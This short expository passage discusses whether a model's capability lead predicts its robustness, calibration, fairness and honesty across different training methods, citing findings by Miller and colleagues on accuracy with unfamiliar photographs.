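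The link comes closest to holding across training methods for accuracy on unfamiliar photographs. Miller and colleagues found that supervised, self-supervised and much older models often fell on the same line when this accuracy was plotted against accuracy on familiar photographs. For calibration, fairness and honesty, the studies either include too few models per method or don't separate the effect of the method from the effects of size, data and developer. Until someone runs the left-out test for these properties, a model's capability lead over one trained differently is not a sound basis for predicting them.
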